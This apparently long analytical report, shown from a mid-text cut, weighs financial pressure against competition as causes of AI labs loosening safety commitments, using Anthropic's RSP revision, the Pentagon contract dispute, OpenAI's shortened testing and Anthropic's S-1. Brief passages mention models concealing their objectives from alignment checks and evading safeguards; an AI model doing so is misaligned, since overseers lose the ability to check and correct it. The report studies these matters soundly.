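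The 30-point gap between the first and last groups fits the financial explanation, but it is weak evidence. The figure for Anthropic and OpenAI comes from only three revisions, and the share of weakenings can vary a lot from one revision to the next. At Google DeepMind, weakenings made up 71% of the changes to existing commitments in the 2025 revision and 38% in the 2026 revision. That 33-point difference is larger than the gap between the groups, even though Google funded the lab both times.

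Treating each developer as one observation shows more clearly how little data there is. Anthropic and OpenAI have the highest shares of the seven developers. If financing had nothing to do with the shares, these two would still rank highest about 5% of the time (1 in 21). But xAI, which ranks fifth, could reasonably count as a lab with outside investors too. If xAI is included, chance alone would produce a ranking at least as favorable to the financial explanation 11% of the time.

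The commitments a lab started with may matter more than its financing. Anthropic's two traced revisions started from 73 and 69 commitments, whereas most of the others started from between 33 and 49. Length alone does not explain the gap, because Anthropic and OpenAI also weakened a larger share of their starting commitments (73%, against 30% for the self-financed developers). Strict wording might explain it, since a lab that has promised it "must" do something cannot strengthen the verb, while a lab that "may" do it can. If every lab were moving toward the same industry norm, those that had promised the most would weaken the most, however they were financed. Anthropic and OpenAI also began with unusually strong safety missions, so their financing is confounded with the kind of promises they made.

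The counts also leave out five smaller Anthropic revisions, including the one that gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust a role in outside reviews. This probably matters less, because even if each revision made five material changes, like the one Zhu traced, and every change strengthened the commitments, the combined share for Anthropic and OpenAI would still be 76%.

A more serious problem is that every change counts equally. Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment counts as one weakening, and so does Microsoft's decision to discuss improvements once a year instead of twice. A lab could make many trivial weakenings and keep the one promise that mattered, or break only that promise. A better study would have people rate the importance of each commitment, without knowing which lab wrote it, before anyone compares the groups.

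### The Pentagon's demand for fewer restrictions

In 2026 the Pentagon made much the same demand of labs that were financed differently. It had given Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each in July 2025. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarizes a court's account of the dispute, reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department in January 2026 to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts.

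Anthropic had already loosened its terms for national security customers in June 2025, when it released Claude models that refused fewer requests involving classified material. But it would not allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Challenge Any Supply Chain Risk Designation* (2026). Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until the 27th to accept the new term.

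The labs responded as follows, mostly according to the Future of Life Institute:

| Lab | Main source of money | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Outside investors | Refused on 26 February |
| OpenAI | Outside investors | Announced a deal for classified networks on 28 February, then added a limit on domestic surveillance after public criticism |
| Google | Parent company's profits | Had agreed to classified use by 1 May, without publicly seeking firm limits |
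| xAI | Mixed | Had joined the Pentagon's AI platform in December 2025, and has stressed military capability rather than limits |

Labs that accepted the Pentagon's terms did not always accept every use. OpenAI says its contract, its technical safeguards and existing law will keep its models from powering autonomous weapons. Google says it still supports the consensus against domestic mass surveillance, and against autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Anthropic, by contrast, insisted on a right to prohibit two uses even if they were lawful, and was prepared to lose the contract to keep that right.

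The government did more than end that contract. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk, a label it had never before applied to an American company. In March the Pentagon ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* quotes court filings in which Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, said that hundreds of millions of dollars of 2026 revenue from defense work were at risk. If other customers also left, the loss could reach several billion, and investors might lose confidence.

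Rao was asking a court to stop the government, so he had reason to stress the damage. Investors still funded Anthropic in May, at about two and a half times its February valuation. They may have admired the refusal, or the company may have been growing so fast that they didn't care.

The labs' need for capital does not predict how they responded. Anthropic kept its restrictions, although the strong version of the financial explanation predicts that a lab dependent on investors will give up a principle that costs it billions. Google needed the money least and accepted. A need for capital therefore does not always override a lab's other aims. But four labs are too few to show that it has no influence, and this case mainly tested pressure from a government, not from investors.

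The responses were not independent either. ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) notes that OpenAI made its deal hours after the government punished Anthropic. By the time Google's deal became public, everyone had seen that the government could punish a lab for refusing, so a lab that would have refused in January might have accepted in April.

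#### Two commitments at one company

Comparing two decisions at Anthropic avoids many of the differences between labs. The company published its new RSP, without the pause commitment, on the day Hegseth met Amodei, and refused Hegseth's demand two days later. It had the same leaders, investors and rivals both times, so none of these can explain by itself why it dropped one commitment and kept the other.

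Anthropic could have lost its place at the frontier if it had paused for a long time. The military restrictions put at risk the revenue that Rao described, which was a small part of what the company was earning by the third quarter. If money or competition determines what a lab gives up, the lab should keep the promises that would do little harm to its business, as Anthropic did when it kept the military restrictions.

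The leaders' beliefs about the two commitments also differed. They had come to think that the pause commitment was badly designed, but Amodei still argued that current AI systems were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons. Cost and belief therefore predict the same result. Separating them would require a promise that the leaders still believed in but could no longer afford, or a cheap one that they had stopped believing in.

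In its new RSP, Anthropic also dropped its promise to keep a list of further capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Keeping a list costs very little, so a change of view or simple tidying up may explain the removal better than a need for money does.

#### The state of the litigation

Anthropic challenged the government in two courts under different laws, and the results conflict. In August 2026, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the Pentagon had acted illegally. She concluded that the government wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticizing it and had no real basis for thinking the company would sabotage its models.

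In September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled two to one for the Pentagon in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority accepted that Anthropic's control over Claude created a security risk under a broader law from 2018. The judges noted that restrictions built into the model had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. They also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI regulation.

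According to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026), the ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defense work. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to agree to Hegseth's demands or risk the same label. Anthropic makes a similar argument in asking the court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

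Anthropic filed that request on 13 October. On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

The two courts were also trying to work out why an organization had acted, and they reached different answers despite having far more evidence than outsiders usually have about a lab. This was partly because they applied different laws, and the D.C. Circuit said it did not dispute Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. But they also disagreed about how much the government's anger at Anthropic's public criticism influenced its decision.

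### Money and safety in other industries

Economists face the same problem when they study ordinary companies. A firm that is short of cash may have more accidents because it spends less on safety, or because bad management causes both the shortage and the accidents. To tell these explanations apart, researchers look for an event that changes some firms' cash for reasons unrelated to safety, and compare those firms with similar ones that the event did not affect.

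For example, suppose injuries at firms that lose cash rise from 40 to 50 per thousand workers, while injuries at unaffected firms rise from 40 to 44. Judging by the unaffected firms, injuries would have risen by 4 anyway, so the loss of cash accounts for the other 6. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It works only if both groups would have followed the same trend without the loss of cash. Nobody can check that directly, so researchers usually look at whether the trends matched beforehand.

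Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, combined injury records from US workplaces with the finances of the companies that owned them, and used several methods to isolate the effect of money. Injury rates were higher at companies with more debt, rose after unexpected losses of cash and fell after unexpected gains. The last result is especially useful because bad management would not explain it, since the companies did not earn the extra money by running their workplaces better.

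They also found that a company's market value falls substantially as its injury rate rises. A company short of cash may therefore cut safety spending even when this hurts its owners in the long run, because it saves money immediately while the injuries come later. Similarly, a lab might skip a safety test in a year when it is struggling to pay for chips, even if its leaders and investors all agree that the test is worth the money.

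*Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) covers a longer period, using data on 35 large US passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. Less profitable airlines had higher rates of accidents and incidents, and the relationship was strongest among the smaller carriers. Because accidents also reduce profits, Rose related safety to earlier profits, which reduces the risk of confusing cause and effect. But bad management may cause both low profits and accidents, and Rose had no event that changed profits at random. The study is therefore weaker evidence of a cause than Cohn and Wardlaw's results on unexpected gains and losses.

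If labs resemble airlines, a shortage of money should affect safety most at smaller labs with few reserves. Google DeepMind's record would then be poor evidence of how other labs behave when they are losing money.

Both studies measured physical harm, whereas a comparison of safety frameworks measures only promises. The closest equivalent to an injury rate would be a record of what each lab does, such as how many days its testers get before each release, but outsiders have only scattered reports of this.

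### Competition without a shortage of money

Credit rating is a useful comparison because competition increased while the main companies were already profitable. Rating agencies assess how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, and the borrower usually pays for the rating. Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated the business until a third agency, Fitch, grew into a serious competitor. Standard & Poor's belonged to the publisher McGraw-Hill, so it was self-financed, much like Google DeepMind.

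*How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) compares industries in which Fitch gained different amounts of business. Where Fitch's market share grew, Moody's and Standard & Poor's gave higher ratings. Those ratings also became worse at predicting defaults and corresponded less closely to the interest rates that investors demanded. Competition appears to have lowered standards at two companies that were not short of money.

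Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) later questioned this conclusion in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* They argued that Fitch's share was larger in certain industries for reasons that also affected those industries' ratings. Once they allowed for lasting differences between industries, they found no evidence that competition had inflated ratings. The dispute is a warning for anyone comparing frontier labs, of which there are only a handful. The two groups of economists had thousands of ratings and still disagreed about a confounder.

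Vehicle inspections provide stronger statistical evidence. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett et al., 2013) analyzed 28 million emissions tests at more than 11,000 private inspection stations in New York State. Stations with more competitors nearby passed vehicles at higher rates and were more likely to lose the customers whose vehicles they failed. This suggests that they passed more vehicles to avoid losing drivers to more lenient stations. Passing a vehicle that should have failed was illegal, so even a legal standard did not fully remove the effect of competition.

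The state also limited what stations could charge for a test, which left them fewer ways to compete. Labs can compete on price and capability, so they may have less reason to compete on leniency. But a customer who wants a model with fewer restrictions is like a driver who wants to pass the test, because other people bear much of the harm. Among the labs' customers, the closest parallel is probably the Pentagon, which searched for suppliers that would accept its terms.

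These studies make it plausible that financial pressure and competition can each lower safety standards without the other. Each study examined only one of them, so comparing the size of the effect on workplace injuries with the size of the effect on emissions tests would not show which pressure is stronger.

### Events that could separate the causes at AI labs

An event that changed one lab's access to money but left its rivals and the evidence about risk mostly unchanged would help isolate the effect of money. Anthropic's sale of shares in November 2026 comes fairly close. It raised a lot of cash, while OpenAI postponed its own sale until 2027. If the need for capital was driving both labs, Anthropic should now be under less pressure than OpenAI to loosen its commitments, at least for a while.

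But Anthropic chose to sell shares when it was doing well. It also expects to spend more than ten times what it raised, and it now has public shareholders who may dislike a pause. If it kept loosening its policy, someone who blames money could reasonably cite any of these facts.

A cleaner test would be a case where a large investor had promised money to one lab but could not pay because an unrelated part of the investor's business had failed. The lab would need money more urgently, but neither its models nor its rivals would have changed. A general fall in AI share prices would be less useful. It would hurt labs that need to sell shares soon more than it would hurt Google, but it might also reflect doubts about AI that change how all the labs behave.

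The best test of competition's effect would be an event that adds or removes a rival for reasons unrelated to the other labs' finances. The Future of Life Institute describes a possible example from June 2026, when the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its new Fable 5 model within days of its release, citing national security. For a time, OpenAI and Google faced a weaker competitor. If competition was making them cut their testing short, they should have taken longer over their next releases. But they could also have become more careful because the order showed that the government might block a model it considered dangerous, or because the government later placed similar restrictions on an OpenAI model.

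With so few labs, researchers could only do a case study of such an event, not a statistical test. The case study would be more convincing if they wrote down beforehand which commitments they would watch, for how long, and what they would expect to see under each explanation.

The Pentagon case may offer a chance to do this. If the full D.C. Circuit reverses the ruling, Anthropic could compete for defense work again, and the timing would depend on judges, not on any lab's need for money. Researchers could record the limits in OpenAI's, Google's and xAI's published terms now, then check whether those companies loosen them when Anthropic returns. If competition weakens safety commitments, they should. But a reversal would also make it safer to refuse the government, which would give the companies a reason to tighten their terms instead.

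## Reading internal documents, investor filings and staff testimony

When Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, it cited stronger competition and weak regulation to the press, but not pressure from investors. A company that had acted because of its rivals would say this, but so would one that had acted because of its investors and didn't want to admit it. People involved in a decision know things that can't be learned from the timing of events or comparisons between labs, such as who asked for the change, but they also have reasons to prefer some explanations over others.

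### What the speaker gains

A lab that blames competition passes some of the responsibility to its rivals, and to governments for failing to restrain them. A lab that says it has learned something looks even better. OpenAI, for example, introduced its 2025 framework by saying it had learned a great deal from its own testing, outside experts and the rest of the field. The least flattering explanation is that investors required the change, because it suggests that the lab gave up its principles for money. Labs will therefore often mention competition or new knowledge even when neither mattered much, but they will rarely blame investors unless investors did matter.

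A lab's admission that investors influenced a reversal is much stronger evidence than its silence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab admits investors' influence 10% of the time when they caused a reversal, and wrongly blames them 1% of the time when they didn't. An admission is then ten times as likely if money was the cause, so it should raise a reader's confidence in that explanation from 50% to 91%. Silence should lower it only from 50% to 48%, because the lab stays silent 90% of the time when money was the cause and 99% of the time when it wasn't. If labs blame competition 80% of the time when it was the cause and 50% of the time when it wasn't, hearing them do so should raise confidence in that explanation only from 50% to 62%.

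The most flattering explanation also depends on the audience. A company that wants a regulator's permission to change its structure may justify the change by stressing how much money it needs, while one accused of greed would much rather talk about the cost of its mission. A remark about money is strong evidence only if the speaker wasn't using it to get something.

### Ranking the sources

The table lists the main kinds of evidence in rough order of the weight they deserve on questions of motive.

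| Source | Why it deserves weight | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Records from the time of the decision, such as emails and minutes | The writer did not yet know how the decision would look later | Outsiders usually see only a selection |
| Sworn testimony | Lying is a crime, and the other side's lawyers ask questions | Witnesses forget, and may know things only secondhand |
| Filings with legal liability, such as an S-1 | Investors can sue over false statements and important omissions | Lawyers write them to cover every risk, and they rarely explain past decisions |
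| Leaks | The author was not addressing the public | Somebody chose what to leak |
| Interviews | A reporter can ask for details | Speakers can be vague at little cost, and readers cannot assess anonymous ones |
| Announcements | They have a clear date and an author who can be held to them | The company controls every word |

These categories overlap. A leaked email that an executive wrote while making a decision is also a record made at the time, so it deserves more weight than a leaked summary by someone who heard about the decision later.

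Legal liability doesn't mean that anyone has checked the document. Anthropic stated on the cover of its S-1 that no regulator had judged the prospectus's accuracy or adequacy. The threat of lawsuits makes an omission from a prospectus more informative than one from a blog post, but only if it concerns facts that investors need. The reason for a policy change eight months earlier may not be such a fact.

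### OpenAI's shortened safety tests

On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) notes that the newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, who described less thorough tests with fewer resources. The cuts affected staff and the outside groups that assess OpenAI's models. According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, testers had six months for GPT-4 but sometimes less than a week under the new schedule. Some researchers also said that OpenAI no longer tested rigorously for risks such as help with biological weapons.

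According to Windows Central, one tester of o3, a model OpenAI was about to release, blamed demand for the rushed safety tests. Press coverage emphasized rivals more. City AM described a company racing to stay ahead of Google, Meta and xAI, and Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) mentioned a former OpenAI researcher's recent warning about an arms race.

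OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. The Decoder reports that Johannes Heidecke, who led the company's safety systems, thought the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. In a separate complaint, a former technical employee called it bad practice to test checkpoints (versions of a model saved before its development is finished) instead of the final model. OpenAI said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final model.

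In its reply, OpenAI explained the shorter schedule without disputing it, so there is little doubt that the schedule shrank. The disagreement is about whether the tests got worse, and why. Automation could plausibly explain some of the time saved, since a computer can put thousands of questions to a model in hours. It helps much less when experts search for dangers that nobody has thought to write a question about.

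The eight people are good witnesses to how much time the testers had, but they may not have known why management chose a particular release date. A former employee said around the same time that safety procedures at OpenAI were so siloed that it was hard to know what the company had promised or whether it had followed through. Testers also have an ordinary professional interest in getting more time. Many outlets carried the story, but they were all repeating one newspaper's reporting, so the number of articles doesn't make it more reliable.

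### The clause about rivals

OpenAI published its new framework four days later, and a spokesperson pointed to it when asked about the shortened tests. The framework requires automated tests for every model it covers. More expensive "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or attacks by human experts, happen when the company's Safety Advisory Group wants more evidence. These rules are consistent with OpenAI's claim that it had found a more efficient way to test, but also with OpenAI having adopted the practice to save time and written it down afterwards.

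The framework also lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards after a rival's high-risk release. To do so, OpenAI must share information showing that its safeguards are still more protective than the rival's, a condition it included "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety".

Fortune (2025) reported that some experts praised the new framework's clearer risk categories and its attention to newer dangers, such as models that replicate themselves or evade safeguards. Others objected, including Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher. Fortune also noted that OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model above "medium" risk.

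Critics of the permission worry that it lets the least careful developer set the standard for everyone. OpenAI would only have to stay slightly stricter than that developer. If other labs adopted similar clauses, each could cite another's reduction to justify its own. The requirement not to meaningfully increase the overall risk should limit this, but OpenAI judges its own compliance. OpenAI's risk-based argument for the clause still has some force, because an attacker could use the unprotected model instead.

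Another passage may matter more in practice. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether the safeguards on any highly capable model are sufficient, it also considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning models that other developers have released. This passage does not require OpenAI to tell the public when a competitor's model affected the decision, so competition could influence an ordinary release without OpenAI invoking the clause that critics noticed.

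These passages are better evidence of competition's influence than a remark in an interview, because OpenAI made its rivals' conduct part of its decision procedure. But they concern safeguards on future models, not how long testers had in April 2025. OpenAI gave four reasons for the update: stronger models needed more planning, releases were more frequent, more labs were building frontier models, and the company had gained experience. It presented the growing number of labs mainly as a reason to share its thinking on safety. OpenAI did not mention money, but as explained above, that barely changes the odds that money mattered.

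### What OpenAI said about capital

OpenAI was much more open about money when it discussed its corporate structure. In 2019 it created a company, controlled by its nonprofit, that capped investors' returns, and explained that it would need billions of dollars for computing and staff. In December 2024 it proposed to replace this arrangement, writing that investors wanted to support the company but at this scale needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness".

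This comes close to saying that investors required the change. However, OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware to accept its plan, and its main argument for the plan was that it needed capital. By itself, the statement would deserve only moderate weight.

Better evidence comes from the investors. The press reported in October 2024 that investors in OpenAI's $6.6 billion round could ask for their money back if the company did not restructure within two years. SoftBank, the Japanese company that led the $40 billion round of March 2025, itself disclosed that the investment could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not complete its restructuring by the end of 2025. SoftBank is a listed company with duties to its shareholders and had no obvious reason to invent such a term. The disclosure identifies an investor, the change it wanted, a deadline and the amount at stake, which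 is about as much detail as an outsider can expect.

Later events suggest that the investors insisted on ordinary shares but not on ending the nonprofit's control of the business. OpenAI gave up its plan to end that control in May 2025, after discussions with the attorneys general. The restructuring it completed in October removed the caps on returns but left the nonprofit formally in control, and SoftBank still completed its investment.

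OpenAI had presented its unusual corporate structure as protection for its mission, but that structure is separate from its safety framework. The publicly known terms concerned the structure and did not require OpenAI to shorten its tests or revise its Preparedness Framework.

### Evidence from Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI and later started its competitor xAI. He sued OpenAI in 2024, arguing that it had betrayed its original nonprofit mission. The dispute made an unusual number of private records public.

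In a December 2018 email, Musk told OpenAI's leaders that without a dramatic change in execution and resources, the company had no chance of being relevant compared with Google and DeepMind. He wrote that several hundred million dollars would not be enough, because OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately". OpenAI published the email to defend itself, so the selection is not neutral. But Musk wrote it years before he sued OpenAI, and it hurts his case. The email is good evidence that the people around OpenAI believed it needed far more capital because of competition from a rival.

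An old document can show that a lab's stated reason predates the motive people suspect. In 2016, three years before OpenAI had outside investors to satisfy, its research director, Ilya Sutskever, wrote in an email that it would make sense to become less open as the company got closer to building advanced AI. He worried that someone unscrupulous with a great deal of hardware could use published research to build something unsafe. People often attribute OpenAI's later secrecy about its research to commercial motives. Money may have contributed, but the company did not invent the safety argument to please investors.

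The court also unsealed private notes from 2017 by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. In one, he asked himself what would get him to a billion dollars. OpenAI objected that Musk's lawyers had taken the notes out of context. Private notes are usually more candid than emails, though people also use them to try out thoughts they later reject. The note concerns personal gain, which is different from a lab's need for capital, since either can exist without the other.

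A witness under oath may still repeat claims he hasn't checked. Sutskever testified in the case in October 2025 about a 52-page memo he had written for OpenAI's independent directors before they tried to dismiss Altman in 2023. In it, he alleged that Altman had a pattern of lying. Under questioning, he said that much of his material had come from another executive, Mira Murati, and that he had not checked some of it with the people concerned. His testimony is strong evidence of what he believed and told the board, but much weaker evidence that each allegation was true.

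All of these records concern events from 2016 to 2023, so they cannot explain directly why testers had only days in 2025.

### Whether money explains only the structure

OpenAI and its investors named money as the reason for its new structure, while testers and journalists blamed demand and competition for its shorter tests. Taken at face value, these accounts suggest that the two decisions had different causes, but some of the difference probably arises because the two kinds of decision leave different records.

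Money could have influenced both OpenAI's decision to issue new kinds of shares and its decision to shorten a test, but left good evidence only of the first. New kinds of shares require contracts, and investors write their conditions into them, whereas a company can shorten a test by choosing an earlier release date. If OpenAI's managers chose that date partly to impress investors, no investor would have had to ask for it, and there might be no document connecting the date to investors.

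Money and competition also overlap in what people said. In December 2024 OpenAI justified its need for capital by pointing to the hundreds of billions of dollars that major companies were investing in AI. Musk had made a similar argument six years earlier. The demand that the o3 tester blamed is ambiguous too, because rivals compete for customers, and revenue from customers persuades investors to pay a high price for shares.

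Still, there are reasons to think the division is partly real. Google's release of Deep Think without new published evaluations suggests that a lab may cut back on testing, or at least on published testing, even when it doesn't need outside money. OpenAI's investors could write precise conditions when they cared about something, and in the known terms from 2024 and 2025, those conditions were about the company's structure.

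That had changed by 2026, when Amazon made much of its investment in OpenAI conditional on a share sale or a technological milestone, which directly rewards technical speed. An explanation that fits the shortened tests of April 2025 may therefore fit later shortened tests less well.

Competition for customers is the more probable immediate cause in April 2025. The need for capital may well have made that competition feel more urgent, but we can't tell by how much from the public evidence. The most useful missing record would be the correspondence in which OpenAI set the release date for o3, especially if someone had argued for a later date and been turned down.

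### Anthropic's memo on Gulf money

In July 2025 WIRED published parts of a message in which Dario Amodei told Anthropic's staff that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. Anthropic had refused Saudi money the year before on national security grounds. Amodei acknowledged that the new policy would probably enrich dictators and said he wasn't thrilled about it. But he thought the region could supply $100 billion or more, and wrote that without this capital "it is substantially harder to stay on the frontier."

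He also attributed the problem to competition. Anthropic had argued against letting companies build large AI data centers in the Gulf, partly because those that did would gain an advantage over those that refused. The effort failed, other companies went ahead, and Anthropic now wanted to reduce its resulting disadvantage. It loosened a standard because competition had increased its need for capital.

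The message is unusually strong evidence. Amodei wrote it while making the decision, for people who knew the company well, and gave the reason least flattering to a lab. Still, he was trying to persuade employees, and staying at the frontier is a more respectable reason to give them than a higher share price. He also expected outsiders to accuse the company of hypocrisy, so he may have written with a leak in mind. But he had more comfortable ways to defend the decision to a suspicious public than predicting that it would enrich dictators.

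Amodei also worried about influence without formal control. He wrote that investors who might contribute to future rounds would have some soft power, which could make their later requests harder to resist. He planned to accept only financial investments and to refuse if they asked for more. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined Anthropic's Series F in September.

The decision was about whose money to take, not about testing or pausing, so it does not show that money ended the pause commitment seven months later. But it is hard to argue that Anthropic's leaders never let the need for capital override a principle, because they did so here and admitted it, at least among themselves, in the year Karnofsky was pushing for the new RSP.

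### What Anthropic told investors about safety and rivals

A draft of Anthropic's prospectus leaked about four weeks before the company filed its S-1 publicly. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked IPO prospectus details steep losses, rapid growth*, reported that the draft showed steep losses and rapid growth and included a warning that AI could end humanity. The public filing contained all three. Few leaks can be checked this well, and a confirmed leak gives readers more reason to trust the same source next time.

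Anthropic's IPO filing contains 69,800 words of risk factors, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Anthropic told investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and said this concern also existed within the company. According to Nolan, Anthropic also warned that its ability to measure whether its models were aligned might decline as they got better at concealing their objectives, and that the insurance industry as a whole might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

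The risk factors a company lists are weak evidence of how likely it thinks those risks are. Companies can be sued for leaving out a risk that later materializes, but rarely for listing one that doesn't, so their lawyers have good reason to list it. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety because it wanted to look as much like a normal company as possible, which is almost the opposite of the conclusion in most headlines.

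The statements about rivals are more useful for working out why a lab weakened its commitments. By Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic told investors that it would take some measures alone, such as having outside evaluators work inside the company, but that slowing the development of frontier models had to involve the whole industry. Anthropic was selling shares, so it had an obvious reason to reassure buyers that it wouldn't pause by itself.

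However, Anthropic had already taken much the same position with other audiences. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) describes a June blog post in which the company suggested that a slowdown might benefit the world if its global peers agreed and someone could enforce it. The February RSP also made most of its promises to delay depend on what competitors did. Anthropic is therefore less likely to have invented the position for the prospectus. Money could still have been an original reason, because the company was raising capital throughout the period and had submitted its confidential draft days before the June post.

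Comparing versions works on filings as well as on safety frameworks. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, found that in its amendment of 2 November, Anthropic warned that it might "imminently" meet its RSP's definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI, a threshold that brings extra safety requirements. The original filing, a week earlier, did not include this warning. Investors could read it as a promise of faster growth or as a sign of new restrictions, so its effect on the share price is hard to guess. As evidence of belief, it shows that the company took the threshold seriously enough to put it in a document that investors could later use in court.

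### Large reserves and larger bills

Reports on the S-1 gave very different totals for Anthropic's cash and its future bills. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) added up seven large contracts, while *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) gave a figure for leases. The amounts are easier to reconcile side by side.

| Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|
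| $122 billion | Cash and short-term investments, according to Tully |
| $131 billion | Money on hand, according to Mowshowitz |
| $417 billion | Future computing and infrastructure leases, according to Hoffman and colleagues |
| $441 billion | The 70% of Tully's seven contracts that Anthropic cannot cancel |
| $630 billion | All seven contracts |
| About $800 billion | Mowshowitz's estimate of all computing commitments |
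| $895.4 billion | Anthropic's own total in the November amendment |

The largest figure is the best one for the full bill. The October filing left the total blank, so early readers had to calculate their own. The amendment covers purchase commitments and leases, including those Anthropic signed after 30 September, and almost all of them are for computing. Commitments were still growing between the two versions, and the one to Google's cloud rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in one week. The two cash figures probably use different dates or definitions.

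Profit also depends on how it is defined. Anthropic reported a net loss of almost $81 billion for the first half of 2026, but most of it came from revaluing notes that investors could convert into shares, which involved no cash. Tully calculates that the business brought in about $3.45 billion more cash than it spent. Rijo reports an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter. The same filing could therefore be cited to show that Anthropic is desperate for money or that it has plenty.

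The share sale brought Anthropic $79.4 billion, and NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports another $26 billion from a private placement. Together with its earlier reserves, that makes about $230 billion. Anthropic expects to pay about $448 billion of its commitments by the end of 2030, or roughly $105 billion a year. If it earned nothing, its reserves would last a little over two years at that rate.

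To cover the remaining $218 billion without raising new money, Anthropic would need about $51 billion a year from revenue, or three-quarters of its annual revenue rate in the third quarter. It would also have to pay its staff and other costs. That would be difficult if revenue stopped growing, but revenue had grown twelvefold in a year. These figures only give a sense of scale, because the payments will be uneven and Anthropic will probably sign more contracts.

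Anthropic therefore had no urgent need for cash in late 2026, but it did need to keep growing. A long pause would put that growth at risk, because the lab could keep selling its existing models but customers might move to better ones. Most of its bills would continue during the pause. This kind of need for capital comes from contracts the lab has already signed, so it exists even if every investor is patient.

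The contracts could also be a result of the reversal. A lab that had promised to stop training when its safeguards were not ready would take a serious risk by reserving computing power it had to pay for even if unused. Such contracts became safer to sign once Anthropic dropped that promise. Anthropic also had an ordinary business reason to sign them. It told investors that short-term computing cost significantly more than capacity under multi-year deals. At least one of the largest commitments, the Amazon cloud deal of April 2026, came two months after the new RSP. The totals in the S-1 therefore overstate the bills Anthropic's leaders faced when they made the decision, and a fair test would use the commitments as they stood in 2025.

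### Who controls Anthropic

The S-1 is also the best public source on whether investors could have ordered a change. The founders get their 50.1% of the votes from a single special share. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed the day before the company priced its shares, still included that share and the Long-Term Benefit Trust's power over the board. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He considers the trust a sensible governance body but not one devoted to AI safety.

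Under these arrangements, outside shareholders can't use their votes to weaken a safety policy against the founders' wishes, so anyone who blames shareholders for a future reversal will need evidence of indirect pressure.

The same argument works less well for February 2026. Anthropic planned to issue the founders' special share immediately before the public sale, so the 50.1% did not yet exist when the company dropped its pause commitment. Finding out what power investors had then, including any right to approve major decisions, would require the earlier charter and the agreements from the private funding rounds.

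## Testing a lab's claim that it changed its mind

Anthropic says it rewrote its RSP because parts of the old policy had failed. Outsiders can't see what the company's leaders believed, but people who have sincerely changed their minds tend to leave different evidence from people looking for an excuse. They have usually argued for the new view before it became convenient, and they keep to it when it works against their interests. Version 3.0 of the RSP is a good case to test because Anthropic explained it at unusual length, and critics have had nine months to compare the explanation with what the company has done since.

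### What Anthropic dropped, kept and added

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. The table follows the comparison by Williams and Freund and the policy text from Anthropic.

| Subject | Earlier policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Anthropic would not train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards | It promises a delay only in two situations that depend on competitors |
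| Future safeguards | Levels of safeguards for two steps beyond current capabilities | Safeguards for the next step only |
| Theft of models by states | Protection required at higher capability levels | Protection recommended to the whole industry |
| AI that does AI research | A written case for safety once a model could replace an entry-level researcher | No such promise, and a higher threshold: a model that could fit two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
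| Dangers covered | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with cyberattacks under assessment | Chemical and biological weapons, and sabotage by AI systems |
| Current safeguards, known as ASL-3 | In force since May 2025 | Anthropic will maintain or improve them |
| Public reporting | Reports on particular models and safeguards | A report on overall risk every three to six months, including some models used only inside the company |

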